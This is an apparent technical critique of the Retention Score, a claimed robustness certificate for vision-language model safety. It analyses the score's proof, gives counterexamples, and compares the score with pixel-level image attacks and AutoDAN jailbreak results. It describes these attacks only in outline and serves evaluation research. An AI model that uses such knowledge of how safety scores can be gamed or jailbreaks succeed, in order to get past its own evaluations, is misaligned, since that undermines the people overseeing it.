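Li and colleagues posted the Retention Score in December 2024 and published it at the AAAI conference in 2025. Unlike the GREAT Score, it always treats "non-toxic" as the correct class and averages over variations of one image $I$, each combined with every prompt on a fixed list $\mathbb{X} = \{T_1, \dots, T_m\}$.

The image generator $G_I(z|I)$ is a diffusion model that turns random numbers $z$ into an image similar to $I$. For one generated image and one prompt, the local score is the clipped margin times the usual constant:

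$$g_I(M, G_I(z|I), T) = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\cdot\big\{M_{nt}(G_I(z|I),T) - M_t(G_I(z|I),T)\big\}^+.$$

The superscript plus means that negative values become zero. Write $I_i$ for the $i$-th generated image. Retention-I is then the average over all $n$ images and $m$ prompts:

$$R_I = \frac{1}{m\,n}\sum_{i,j} g_I(M, I_i, T_j).$$

The algorithm computes this with two nested loops:

1. Draw a fresh list of Gaussian random numbers $z$ and generate an image from it.
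2. Submit the image to the VLM together with the first prompt and collect the answer.
3. Pass the answer to the judge, which returns a toxic and a non-toxic score.
4. Subtract the toxic score from the non-toxic score, replace a negative result with zero, multiply by $\sqrt{\pi/2}$ and add the result to a running total.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the same image for each remaining prompt.
6. Go back to step 1 until there are $n$ images, then divide the total by $m \times n$.

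Suppose a tester uses two prompts and three generated images. The VLM produces six answers, and the table gives each answer's non-toxic score, followed by its clipped margin.

| | Image A | Image B | Image C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.95 → 0.90 | 0.80 → 0.60 | 0.40 → 0 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.70 → 0.40 | 0.60 → 0.20 | 0.99 → 0.98 |

The clipped margins add up to 3.08, so their average is 0.513 and the score is

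$$R_I = 1.2533 \times \frac{3.08}{6} \approx 0.643.$$

One of the six answers, for image C with prompt 1, is toxic and has a raw margin of −0.2. Because of clipping, the result doesn't reflect how toxic that answer is, and would still be 0.643 even if the judge had given it a non-toxic score of 0.01. A second VLM would also get 0.643 if all six of its answers had a non-toxic score of about 0.757, though none of them would be toxic. Readers therefore can't tell from the score how often the model produced toxic text, even on the images the tester used.

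### The ceiling of 1.2533

No margin can exceed 1, so the Retention Score has the same kind of ceiling as the linear smoothing radius:

$$R_I \le \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}} \approx 1.2533$$

for every model, every image and every list of prompts, and more samples don't help. The same limit applies to the GREAT Score and to Retention-T, which multiply a clipped margin by the same constant.

A model reaches the maximum score only if every answer is rated perfectly non-toxic, but it can come close by refusing every request. When Google's Gemini blocks a request, Li and colleagues count the toxicity as zero, so each blocked request adds the full 1.2533 to the total.

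If we take the score literally as a radius, its ceiling also limits what the method can certify. MiniGPT-4 takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, which hold 150,528 colour values. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an L2 change of 1.2533 spread evenly over all of them changes each value by about 0.0032, roughly four fifths of one step on the usual 256-level scale. Even a model with a perfect score would therefore have no certificate against a uniform shift of one step.

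### Retention-T: rewording the prompt

For the text score, the image stays fixed and the prompts vary. The generator $G_T(z|T)$ is DiffuSeq, a diffusion model that rewrites a sentence while trying to keep its meaning. Each paraphrase then passes through BART, a language model trained to restore damaged text. BART's two halves serve as the encoder $s$ and the decoder $\psi$. Write $T' = \psi(s(G_T(z|T)))$ for the sentence that comes out. The local score is

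$$g_T(T') = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\cdot\big\{M_{nt}(I,T') - M_t(I,T')\big\}^+,$$

and Retention-T averages it over $n$ paraphrases of each of the $m$ prompts, where $T'_{ij}$ is the $i$-th reworded version of prompt $j$:

$$R_T = \frac{1}{m\,n}\sum_{i,j} g_T(T'_{ij}).$$

This time the algorithm starts with the prompts. For each of the $m$ prompts, the tester generates $n$ paraphrases, drawing new random numbers $z$ for each one. BART encodes and decodes each paraphrase, and the VLM receives the decoded sentence together with the fixed image. The judge scores the VLM's answer, and the tester clips the margin, multiplies it by the constant and adds it to the total. After the last prompt, the tester divides the total by $m \times n$.

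The paraphrase goes through BART, even though the VLM could read it directly, because the theorem measures changes to a prompt in BART's vector space. The score therefore describes a system in which BART rewrites every prompt before the VLM reads it. It does not describe a chatbot that reads its users' words directly.

For their experiments, Li and colleagues took 20 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of 520, and paraphrased each 50 times to get 1,000 prompts. Some of the published samples are garbled, such as "What are viruss that infect and destroys data?" A VLM may fail to answer a garbled request because it can't make sense of it, and a judge of compliance could then count that failure as a safe response.

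The Llama judge for text rates compliance from 1 to 5, but the formula requires two scores that add up to 1, and the paper doesn't give the conversion. A natural choice would turn a rating of 1 into a non-toxic score of 1 and a rating of 5 into a score of 0, with equal steps in between. Other conversions would produce different values of Retention-T from the same answers.

### What the theorem claims

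Li and colleagues present both scores as certificates. Their theorem has two conditions for a given image $I$ and set of prompts $\mathbb{X}$. The original image must get a non-toxic verdict with every prompt $T$ in $\mathbb{X}$, meaning $M_{nt}(I,T) \ge M_t(I,T)$, and the number of generated samples $n$ must approach infinity. According to the theorem, two bounds then hold "almost surely", meaning with probability 1.

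For images, the bound is

$$M_{nt}(I+\Delta,\,T) \ge 0.5 \quad\text{whenever}\quad \|\Delta\|_2 < R_I.$$

In words, no change to the original image with an L2 size below Retention-I brings the non-toxic score under the threshold.

For text, it is

$$M_{nt}(I,\,\psi(s(T)+\Delta)) \ge 0.5 \quad\text{whenever}\quad \|\Delta\|_2 < R_T.$$

Retention-T applies to changes in the prompt's vector. If a change is shorter than Retention-T, the sentence decoded from the changed vector leads to an answer with a non-toxic score at or above the threshold.

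These claims are strong because they apply to the plain VLM with its judge, whereas a smoothing certificate covers only a vote over noisy copies. They also apply to each prompt on the list separately, even though the score is an average over all of them. In the worked example, if we pretend that three images were enough, the theorem would guarantee that no change smaller than 0.643 to the original image makes the model's answer toxic for prompt 1 or prompt 2. Yet prompt 1 did produce a toxic answer on image C. This doesn't contradict the guarantee if image C is more than 0.643 from the original, but it gives some reason to doubt that an average can support this kind of guarantee, and the published proof doesn't resolve this doubt.

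The requirement of infinitely many samples is a less serious problem in itself, but it means the theorem doesn't directly cover any score a tester can compute. The paper has no counterpart to the GREAT Score's theorem on sample size. In the main image experiments, each score is an average over 50 generated images. For that sample size, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that the average is within about 0.24 of the true mean at 95% confidence, which is a large margin for a score of 0.643. The actual error is probably smaller, because the inequality allows for the most scattered results possible.

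### From one photograph to a group of faces

Retention-I is defined using generated variations of an image $I$, but in their experiments Li and colleagues generated images from text descriptions instead. They gave the image generator Stable Diffusion descriptions such as "a natural and professional photograph of a woman's detailed face" for four groups (women, men, old people and young people), and generated 50 faces per group for open models and 100 per group for commercial services.

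The procedure uses no original photograph, so in practice the score is conditional on a group, such as women's faces generated by Stable Diffusion, and averages over it. An auditor can reasonably use this score to test whether a model behaves worse when the picture shows an old person than when it shows a young one. But the theorem guarantees a radius around a particular image $I$, and this procedure has no such image. Two faces generated from the same description can show different people under different lighting, and the L2 distance between them is likely to be many times the ceiling of 1.2533.

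### The case for the score

Li and colleagues give three reasons to prefer their method to running attacks. The first is that a model that withstands today's attacks may fail against a stronger one next year, whereas with certified robustness "no attacks can break the certificate". This advantage exists only if the proof behind the certificate is correct.

The Retention Score can be computed from a model's answers alone, so Li and colleagues could compute it for GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision. Attacks like those of 2023 work best with access to a model's internal parameters, which companies don't publish. The Retention Score also requires less access than the GREAT Score, which requires a commercial classifier's output probabilities. A VLM only has to return text, because the tester supplies the judge that scores it.

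The remaining argument is cost. An attack adjusts its image over many rounds, and each round requires a pass through the model and a calculation of gradients. The Retention Score requires one answer per combination of image and prompt. Li and colleagues write the computing time as

$$T(R) = O\big(m\,N_s\,T(M) + N_s\,T(G)\big),$$

where $N_s$ is the number of generated samples, $T(M)$ the time for one answer and its verdict, and $T(G)$ the time to generate one sample. The cost grows in proportion to the number of prompts and to the number of samples. With 50 images and 50 prompts, the tester generates 50 images and collects 2,500 answers. The formula fits Retention-I better than Retention-T, because an image can serve for all the prompts while every prompt needs paraphrases of its own. For text, the second term should therefore also contain the factor $m$.

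Both Retention scores took less time to compute than the corresponding attacks. On four data-centre GPUs, Retention-I took 32.5 minutes for LLaVA, while the image attack took 1,005 minutes, about 31 times as long. For InstructBLIP, the image attack took less than 5 times as long as Retention-I. Retention-T took about a day for each model, roughly half as long as the text attack.

Li and colleagues suggest that developers report the score in model cards, which describe a model's properties and risks to its users. The test would be useful there because it works on any commercial model and takes little computation. It takes little computation because it doesn't search for inputs that make the model fail. The prompts are provocative, but the images are ordinary faces and the paraphrases are random rewordings. The test measures how harmless the answers are on average for such inputs, and a claim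 about the worst input within a radius follows from that average only through the theorem.

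## Whether the Retention Score theorem holds

The theorem is false as stated. Some models meet all its conditions and still produce toxic text after a perturbation much smaller than their Retention Score. One can construct such models from the papers' own formulas. Li and colleagues' appendix proof relies on their earlier proof for the GREAT Score, so it has the same errors. A modified version of the score gives a valid certificate, but only for a smoothed model and usually with a much smaller radius.

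### The proof in six steps

Let $h(x)$ be the clipped margin at image $x$ with a fixed prompt, a number between 0 and 1, and let $G(z)$ be the image that the generator makes from the random numbers $z$. For one prompt and unlimited samples, the score is $R = \sqrt{\pi/2}\;\mathbb{E}[h(G(z))]$.

1. The certified radius is the margin divided by the plain model's Lipschitz constant. This is correct, but nobody knows that constant for a VLM.
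2. By Stein's lemma, averaging over Gaussian noise supplies a Lipschitz constant of $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$. This is also correct. The generator's random numbers have $\sigma = 1$, so Li and colleagues use $\sqrt{2/\pi}$.
3. They apply this constant to a change $\Delta$ added to every generated image:
$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[h(G(z)+\Delta)] - \mathbb{E}[h(G(z))]\,\big| \le \sqrt{2/\pi}\;\|\Delta\|_2.$$
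4. Multiplying by $\sqrt{\pi/2}$ shows that the average local score falls by at most $\|\Delta\|_2$, so it stays positive as long as $\|\Delta\|_2 < R$.
5. From the positive average they conclude that no such change makes the VLM's answer toxic.
6. They average over the prompts and treat the result as a radius for each prompt on the list.

The algebra in step 4 is correct, but steps 3, 5 and 6 each contain a separate error, so correcting only one of them would not be enough to prove the theorem.

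The theorem is about $I+\Delta$, a changed version of the original image, but after the first step the proof evaluates the VLM only on generated images and never connects them to $I+\Delta$. The proof's wording is also weaker than the theorem's. Li and colleagues introduce the inequality in step 3 with "suppose", and they write that below the threshold it is "highly probable" that the local score is zero. A local score of zero means a toxic or borderline answer, so that sentence gets the direction backwards. Even with the direction corrected, a high probability would not be a guarantee.

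### Changing the noise and changing the picture

Stein's lemma limits what happens when the Gaussian noise shifts. In a generator, the noise is the input $z$, so the lemma gives

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[h(G(z+w))] - \mathbb{E}[h(G(z))]\,\big| \le \sqrt{2/\pi}\;\|w\|_2,$$

where $w$ is a shift of the random numbers. An attacker doesn't shift these numbers. The attacker takes a finished picture and changes its pixels, which is the $\Delta$ of step 3.

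The history of the GREAT Score proof shows where the two got mixed up. In the 2023 version, Li and colleagues equated the average over generated images with $h$ averaged over Gaussian noise in the pixels, which is wrong for most generators. In the 2024 version, they replaced $h$ in that equation with $h$ applied to the generator's output, and an editing note left in the text marks the change. The new equation is correct if the average is taken at zero shift, but the next lines still add $\Delta$ to the generated image, which the new equation doesn't support.

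Step 3 works in the simple case where the generator only adds Gaussian noise to the original image, so that $G(z) = I + z$. Then $G(z)+\Delta = I + (z+\Delta)$, so shifting the image is the same as shifting the noise, and the method becomes ordinary randomized smoothing with $\sigma = 1$.

At the other extreme, suppose the generator always returns $I$. The judge gives the VLM's answer for $I$ a perfect non-toxic score, but the answer becomes fully toxic once the first pixel value rises by at least 0.1. Every sample gets the perfect score, so the Retention Score is 1.2533. Raising the first pixel value by 0.1 lowers the average clipped margin from 1 to 0, but the inequality in step 3 allows a drop of at most 0.08.

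Letting the generator's output vary slightly doesn't help much. With $G(z) = I + 0.01z$, a sample would have to fall ten standard deviations from the mean to reach the toxic region, so the score is still effectively 1.2533. The correct Lipschitz constant for this generator is about 80, a hundred times the one in the proof. With that constant, even a perfect score would justify a radius of only 0.0125.

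Stable Diffusion, which Li and colleagues used, lies between the two extremes. It varies faces, hair and lighting, but it works in a compressed space with far fewer numbers than the image has pixel values, so most pixel changes can't be produced by shifting its random numbers. When a shift does produce a given pixel change in one generated face, the same shift will generally change the next face differently.

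The Retention Score also has the wrong units for a radius in image space. Its unit is the standard deviation of the generator's input, so it doesn't shrink when pixel values are scaled down, as a real radius would. The Retention Score theorem allows images on any numerical scale. Suppose a tester stores images on a scale where white is 0.001 instead of 1, and multiplies the values by 1,000 before the VLM reads them. The answers and the score stay the same, but two images of 224 × 224 pixels can now differ by at most $0.001 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.39$ in L2. A score of 0.5 would then guarantee that no image could make the model toxic.

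### A positive average and a toxic image

Now grant the generator that makes step 3 valid, $G(z) = I + z$. The conclusion in step 5 still fails.

Suppose a VLM is fully toxic when the first pixel value is between 0.1 and 0.1001 higher than in the original image, and completely harmless otherwise. About 4 in 100,000 noisy copies fall in this range, so the score is 1.2533 to four decimal places. A tester with 50 images would have a 0.2% chance of seeing any toxic answer. Yet an attacker needs to change only one value by 0.1, less than a tenth of the supposed radius.

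Every inequality up to step 4 holds for this model. If all the noisy copies shift by 0.1, nearly all of them stay outside the slab, so the average remains close to its maximum. But a positive average means only that some of the answers are non-toxic. The counterexample still works if the score falls and rises smoothly across the slab, so it doesn't depend on a discontinuous model.

If step 3 held for every generator, the argument would prove that no single change shorter than $R$, added to all the generated images at once, could make every answer toxic. That is a different and much harder attack than changing one image to make its answer toxic. For the GREAT Score, Li and colleagues go from this result to the minimum perturbation of individual images by asserting that such a perturbation brings the margin to zero "almost surely". It does so for the image it was built for, but the other images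 may each need a different change.

A similar construction also gives a counterexample to the GREAT Score's theorem, which is about an average radius. It uses a classifier that is certain and correct except in thin stripes, where the first pixel value lies within 0.00005 of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. Every image is within 0.1 of a stripe, so the true global robustness is at most 0.1. If the generator spreads that pixel value evenly between 0 and 1, only 0.05% of its images fall inside a stripe, and the GREAT Score is about 1.253.

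Real classifiers don't have stripes this regular, but adversarial examples are generally rare among random inputs and close to ordinary ones. In that situation, an average over samples is least informative about how close the nearest failure is.

### Weak prompts and clipped margins

The average over prompts has the same weakness. Suppose 19 of 20 prompts always get perfectly harmless answers. With the twentieth, the VLM is harmless on the original image and on images within 0.001 of it, and fully toxic on all others. This prompt adds almost nothing to the score, which is 1.2533 × 19/20, or about 1.19. All 20 prompts satisfy the theorem's condition, because the original image gets a non-toxic verdict with each of them. The theorem therefore gives the twentieth prompt a radius of 1.19, more than a thousand times its true radius of 0.001.

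Li and colleagues assume in the proof that the prompts are drawn independently from one distribution. This could support a statement about the average prompt, but not a guarantee for each prompt on the list. The difference matters because an attacker who can choose the prompt will choose the one for which the model is least robust.

Clipping negative margins to zero keeps toxic samples from offsetting safe ones in the average. If a VLM is fully toxic on half of the samples and fully safe on the rest, its raw margins average zero, which is exactly on the threshold, but its Retention Score is 0.627. If 60% of the samples are fully toxic and the rest are fully safe, the average non-toxic score is 0.4, so the smoothed model gives a toxic verdict even without an attack, but the Retention Score is still 0.501. The clipped score would therefore not be a valid radius even if the theorem were only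 about a smoothed model.

Li and colleagues may have clipped the margin because the form of Stein's lemma they cite covers functions with values in [0,1]. But the same constant is valid for the unclipped margin, so they could have kept the negative margins without changing the formula.

### A more confident judge

Like the GREAT Score, the Retention Score depends on how confident the scores are, whereas the minimum perturbation depends only on where they cross 0.5. A tester can sharpen a judge by replacing each non-toxic score $p$ with

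$$p' = \frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}, \qquad k > 1.$$

The transformation leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged and moves every other score further from 0.5 in the same direction. No verdict changes, so the minimum perturbation of every image stays the same. But if every answer had a score of 0.6, setting $k = 10$ would raise those scores to 0.983 and the Retention Score from 0.251 to 1.211. In the limit, where the judge reports only 0 or 1, the Retention Score is 1.2533 times the share of non-toxic answers.

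If the theorem were true, it would also hold for the sharpened judge, so a tester could enlarge the proved radius at will without changing the VLM.

Some of Li and colleagues' own measurements point to the same problem. In a 2022 workshop version of the GREAT Score, they attacked 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers and found successful perturbations whose average size per classifier was between 0.55 and 0.65. The calibrated scores they published in 2024 for the same classifiers range from 0.909 to 1.216. A valid lower bound on the same images could not exceed those averages.

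However, the 2024 version also reports much larger attack averages, from 1.084 to 1.943, and the calibrated scores stay below these. The later attack took twice as many steps, each half as long, which doesn't obviously explain why its averages were two to three times as high. The two papers may not have measured the same thing, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the counterexamples. But if both measurements are sound and comparable, the scores should be judged against the smaller perturbations.

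### Text that jumps

For prompts, Li and colleagues repeat the argument with a change $\Delta$ to the vector that BART's encoder produces. Their lemma assumes that the judged VLM has a continuous slope around the vectors of all prompts. But BART's decoder returns whole sentences. Under ordinary deterministic decoding, moving the vector slightly usually leaves the sentence unchanged, but the sentence changes abruptly when the vector crosses a border.

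The lemma takes the Lipschitz constant to be the steepest slope at the vectors of actual prompts. This is an error because it ignores the borders between prompts, where the jumps happen. The slope is zero at any prompt that doesn't lie exactly on a border. If no prompt does, the constant is zero, and dividing the margin by it would give every prompt an infinite radius.

These jumps remain after averaging over paraphrases. DiffuSeq starts from Gaussian noise, but it returns ordinary sentences, and there are only finitely many sentences up to a given length. Their vectors are separate points with no continuous noise around them. As $\Delta$ grows, the average score stays constant until one paraphrase crosses a border, and then it jumps. A function that changes only in jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the text version of step 3 can hold only if no change to the vectors, however large,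 alters the average. The corresponding inequality for images is true for one useful type of generator, but paraphrasing gives no such case for text.

Li, Chen and Ho (2026) extend the approach to text-only language models in *GRE Score*. They generate new prompts, measure the margin in refusal scores, and compare eight models on five dimensions, including safety and privacy. They report rankings consistent with an attack-based benchmark and a speedup of 5 to 8 times, and they again describe the framework as a textual robustness certificate. To certify robustness in the sense used here, the proof would need either noise that spreads across the boundaries between sentences or a way of counting edits to the text itself.

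### How many samples

Li and colleagues justify the limit of infinitely many samples with the central limit theorem, which describes how the error of an average is distributed. They need the strong law of large numbers instead, which guarantees that the average converges to its true value with probability 1. The mistake is easy to correct and casts no doubt on the convergence.

By the GREAT Score's own theorem on sample size, an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence requires

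$$n \ge \frac{32 \times 2.718 \times \ln 40}{0.05^2} \approx 128{,}000$$

generated images. Put into the same formula, the 500 images that Li and colleagues used guarantee an error of at most 0.80, which is of little use for a score that can't exceed 1.2533. The derivation also drops the factor $\sqrt{\pi/2}$ "for simplicity". Restoring it raises the requirement to about 202,000.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the same accuracy with only 1,159 images. For Retention-T, with 20 fixed prompts and 50 independent paraphrases of each, it bounds the error below 0.054 with 95% confidence. For Retention-I, multiplying the number of images by the number of prompts overstates the amount of evidence, because each generated image is used with every prompt and the answers are not independent.

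More samples would bring the measured score closer to its true average, but in the counterexamples that average is itself far above the minimum perturbation, so even a million samples would give the wrong radius.

### A certificate that does follow

Randomized smoothing supplies what the proof lacks. Replace the generator with additive Gaussian noise, keep negative margins, and treat each prompt separately. For prompt $T_j$, the smoothed margin is

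$$\bar{m}_j(I) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[M_{nt}(I+\sigma z,\,T_j) - M_{t}(I+\sigma z,\,T_j)\big].$$

The tester draws $n$ independent noisy copies for each of $m$ prompts and computes the sample average $\hat{m}_j$. The average could be too high by chance, so the tester subtracts an allowance. Each margin lies between −1 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that $\hat{m}_j$ exceeds the true value by more than $t$ is at most $e^{-nt^2/2}$. Splitting a total error probability $\alpha$ equally among the $m$ prompts gives

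$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(m/\alpha)}{n}}.$$

With confidence of at least $1-\alpha$, all the true smoothed margins are then above $\hat{m}_j - t$. Dividing the lowest of these values by the Lipschitz constant gives the radius:

$$r = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;\min_j\,\big(\hat{m}_j - t\big).$$

If $r$ is positive, no image change with an L2 norm below $r$ lowers the average non-toxic score to 0.5 for any prompt on the list. If $r$ is zero or negative, there is no certificate. If the VLM samples its words at random, each noisy copy needs a fresh answer.

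Suppose $\sigma = 0.25$, with 20 prompts and 1,000 noisy copies for each. The weakest prompt has an average margin of 0.80 and the other 19 have 0.98. At 95% confidence the allowance is 0.109, which leaves 0.691 for the weakest prompt and a radius of 0.216. The weakest prompt's smoothed non-toxic score is at least 0.845, so Cohen's formula gives a larger radius of 0.254 from the same data. The Retention formula, given the same answers, would return at least 1.217.

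| | Retention-I | Repaired certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Image generator | Gaussian noise added to the image |
| Negative margins | Set to zero | Kept |
| Prompts | Average | Weakest |
| Finite samples | No allowance | Allowance subtracted |
| System covered | Plain VLM with judge | Average verdict over noisy copies |
| Result in the example | At least 1.217 | 0.216, or 0.254 with Cohen's formula |

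The repaired theorem no longer covers the plain VLM, and that coverage was the most attractive part of the original. The thin-slab model shows why sampling can't restore it. Sharpening the judge can still change the radius, but this is now legitimate because sharpening changes the smoothed system's average score and so produces a different system.

A similar repair is possible for prompts. Instead of using a paraphraser, the tester adds Gaussian noise directly to BART's vector and decodes $\psi(s(T)+\sigma z)$. Noise spread over the whole space averages out the jumps between sentences, and the same formula gives a radius. That radius is still a distance in BART's vector space, so covering attacks that replace words or add a suffix requires certificates that count token edits.

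### What the original score still measures

A clipped margin is never above 1, and it is zero whenever the answer is toxic. The average clipped margin therefore can't exceed the share of non-toxic answers, which gives

$$\text{share of non-toxic answers} \;\ge\; \frac{R}{1.2533}.$$

This holds for the plain VLM with any generator and any list of prompts. A score of 1.2, for instance, means the judge accepted at least 95.7% of the answers. The tester has to subtract an allowance for sampling error before making a claim about images or paraphrases outside the sample.

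The corrected use of Stein's lemma adds some robustness to this reading. Suppose someone shifts the generator's random numbers by a vector $w$, so that it tends to produce somewhat different faces. By the argument behind Cohen's formula, the share of non-toxic answers is still at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{R}{1.2533}\right) - \|w\|_2\right).$$

With a true score of 1.2 and a shift of length 0.5, that is 89%. This shift is small compared with a vector of 10,000 standard Gaussian random numbers, which typically has a length of about 100. The bound also doesn't cover the changes to pixels or words that VLM attackers make.

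Even as a bound on the share of non-toxic answers, the score wastes information, because the tester already has every verdict and could count them. In the earlier example with two prompts and three images, the score of 0.643 implies that at least 51% of the answers were non-toxic, when five of the six (83%) actually were.

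## What the Retention Score experiments show

The Retention Score might still predict which models are vulnerable to attacks, even though it isn't a certified radius. If models with higher scores reliably had lower attack success rates, testers could use the score to decide where an attack is worth the extra compute.

Most of the published evidence concerns rankings, which researchers compare with Spearman's rank correlation. Rank $n$ models by score and again by their results under attack, and write $d_i$ for the difference between the two ranks of model $i$. Then

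$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders tend to give values near zero.

### Seventeen image classifiers

The GREAT Score, the image-classifier method behind the Retention Score, has had the larger test. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by the share of test images they still get right under AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks. Li and colleagues scored 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers from the leaderboard and reported a rank correlation of 0.66 with its order. (The scores they print give 0.62.)

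The score agreed less with AutoAttack when Li and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the same 500 generated images they used for the score. The correlation fell to 0.37, which is too low to rule out chance at the usual 5% level with only 17 models. Some disagreement is unavoidable, since AutoAttack's rankings on the generated images and on the real test images correlate at only 0.73. Li and colleagues also point out that AutoAttack's ranking changes slightly with the size of the perturbation, and they regard the two methods as complementary.

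They then calibrated the score, which raised its correlation with RobustBench to 0.90. A classifier's raw outputs can be any numbers, so they have to be squeezed into the range from 0 to 1 before anyone can compute a margin. Softmax does this for all classes together, so that the results add up to 1, while the sigmoid function treats each class separately. A setting called temperature controls how extreme the results are. Li and colleagues tried four combinations and reported the best correlation they achieved with each:

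| Rescaling of the outputs | Correlation with RobustBench | Correlation with AutoAttack on generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | −0.50 | −0.53 |
| Softmax, then sigmoid | −0.25 | −0.27 |
| Sigmoid | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Sigmoid, then softmax | 0.90 | 0.69 |

Softmax is the standard choice for classifiers, but the models that scored higher with it tended to do worse under attack. Rescaling leaves the classifiers' decisions essentially unchanged, so the ranking depends heavily on a choice unrelated to robustness.

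The 0.90 would probably also be lower for new models. Li and colleagues chose the temperature by searching from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.00001 for the value whose ranking best matched the perturbation sizes found by another attack. They tuned it on the same 17 classifiers that they then compared with RobustBench, and they picked the best of the four combinations after seeing the results.

The ImageNet experiment used softmax because the sigmoid version breaks down with 1,000 classes. Across five classifiers, the correlation with RobustBench was 0.8, compared with 0.6 for AutoAttack on generated images. A table caption in the paper gives 0.9 and 0.872, but the printed figures yield 0.8 and 0.6. This is a good result for standard softmax, though five models is a small sample.

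Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, removed the need for attacks in the calibration by choosing the temperature at which the scores best matched the classifiers' accuracy on unaltered images. The resulting correlation with RobustBench was 0.871 for the 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers and 1.000 for the five ImageNet ones. However, the method relies on the observation that more accurate models also tend to be more robust within the same family of defences. Much of the correlation may therefore be due to accuracy, which is easier to measure.

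Shah and colleagues also split the score by class. "Cat" was the weakest class in 76% of the CIFAR-10 classifiers, and classifiers with higher overall scores tended to have larger gaps between their best and worst classes.

Li and colleagues made a small test of whether the score can find weak groups within one model. They attacked DeepFace, one of the six gender-classification services they had scored, with up to 100 queries per image:

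| Group of faces | GREAT Score | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.979 | 84.4% |
| Without eyeglasses | 0.969 | 89.0% |
| Young | 0.774 | 72.6% |
| With eyeglasses | 0.763 | 65.8% |

The score correctly identified the weaker group in both intended comparisons: old versus young, and eyeglasses versus no eyeglasses. The same kind of comparison gave less consistent results for VLMs.

### Three VLMs under image attack

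Li and colleagues tested Retention-I on MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA, each built on a 13-billion-parameter language model. They combined the 50 generated faces for each group with 50 prompts drawn at random from the "challenging" part of RealToxicityPrompts, and used Perspective to evaluate the answers.

For comparison, the experiments also included the image attack of Qi and colleagues, which adjusts the pixels step by step to make the model more likely to produce a set of harmful texts. The attack could change each colour value by at most 16/255 of the brightness range. The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of answers to the altered images that Perspective marked as toxic. Each cell below gives the Retention-I score, then the ASR.

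| Group of faces | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.612 / 40.9% | 0.504 / 49.7% | 0.287 / 58.9% |
| Old | 0.592 / 43.3% | 0.565 / 47.8% | 0.264 / 64.7% |
| Women | 0.562 / 42.1% | 0.486 / 52.0% | 0.226 / 57.7% |
| Men | 0.544 / 42.6% | 0.497 / 50.4% | 0.197 / 52.2% |
| Average | 0.577 / 42.5% | 0.513 / 50.0% | 0.243 / 58.4% |
| Rank correlation across groups | −0.4 | −1.0 | +0.8 |

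As Li and colleagues hoped, the higher a model's average score, the lower its average attack success rate (ASR). But the comparison covers only three models, and a score unrelated to attack success would rank them correctly one time in six.

If the score is useful, face groups with higher scores should have lower ASRs. The paper doesn't check this, but its results for the four groups make the check possible. For InstructBLIP, ranking the groups by score gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by ASR, which would happen by chance one time in 24. For MiniGPT-4 the correlation is weak, but the groups' ASRs differ by only 2.3 percentage points, so there may be little to predict.

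For LLaVA, groups with higher scores tended to have higher ASR, the opposite of what a robustness score should show. The score ranks the groups young, old, women, men from most to least robust, while the order from highest to lowest ASR is old, young, women, men. Only the first two groups swap places, so $\sum d_i^2 = 2$ and $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. LLaVA also has by far the largest differences in ASR, with 12.5 points between old people and men. An auditor who relied on Retention-I would have flagged men's faces as the group where LLaVA was least robust, although that group had the lowest ASR.

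Pooling all 12 combinations of model and group gives a correlation of −0.88, nearly all of which comes from differences between the three models. The pooled figure therefore adds little to the three averages.

The ASR also counts every toxic answer to an altered image, including those the model would have given without the attack. In the earlier tests by Qi and colleagues, about a third of MiniGPT-4's answers were toxic even with an ordinary image. Those tests counted toxicity differently, but much of the 42.5% here may also be unrelated to the attack. Retention-I measures how harmless the answers are without an attack, so it would agree with the ASR to some extent even if it couldn't predict how much harm an attack adds.

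The attack results may not rank these models reliably. Qi and colleagues found that MiniGPT-4 gave the most toxic answers under attack and LLaVA the fewest, the reverse of Li and colleagues' order. Qi and colleagues started from a picture of a panda instead of faces, and they may also have allowed changes of a different size. But if such choices can reverse the order of three models, a score's agreement with one attack experiment is weak evidence that it measures robustness in general.

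### Text attacks and base models

For Retention-T, Li and colleagues used their 1,000 paraphrased AdvBench requests and the Llama judge. For the attack, they ran 200 rounds of AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm that keeps the most successful jailbreak prompts and recombines them in each round.

The researchers used a different method to measure the attack's success than to compute the Retention Score. They searched each answer for phrases that usually signal a refusal, such as "I cannot", "I apologize" or "illegal", and counted the attack as successful if they found none. This method can mistake an answer for a refusal if the model explains how to do something but adds that it is illegal, and it can count nonsense as compliance.

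The models with higher Retention Scores were again the ones that better resisted attack. LLaVA had the highest score (0.342) and the lowest attack success rate (9.4%), followed by MiniGPT-4 (0.207 and 46.1%) and InstructBLIP (0.164 and 84.5%). If the image and text tests were independent, a score unrelated to robustness would have a 1 in 36 chance of ranking the models correctly in both.

LLaVA is the most robust of the three models in the text test and the least robust in the image test. The two tests use different prompts and different definitions of harm, so a model can refuse dangerous requests and still continue an abusive sentence. A single robustness score for a VLM would hide this difference.

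Li and colleagues also compared each VLM with the text-only language model on which it is built. The VLM received an image of random noise along with the prompt, and the language model received the prompt alone. They report the differences, from which we can work out the values for the base models:

| System | Retention-T | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Base model of LLaVA | 0.429 | 1.0% |
| LLaVA | 0.342 | 9.4% |
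| Base model of InstructBLIP | 0.330 | 28.6% |
| Base model of MiniGPT-4 | 0.209 | 46.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.207 | 46.1% |
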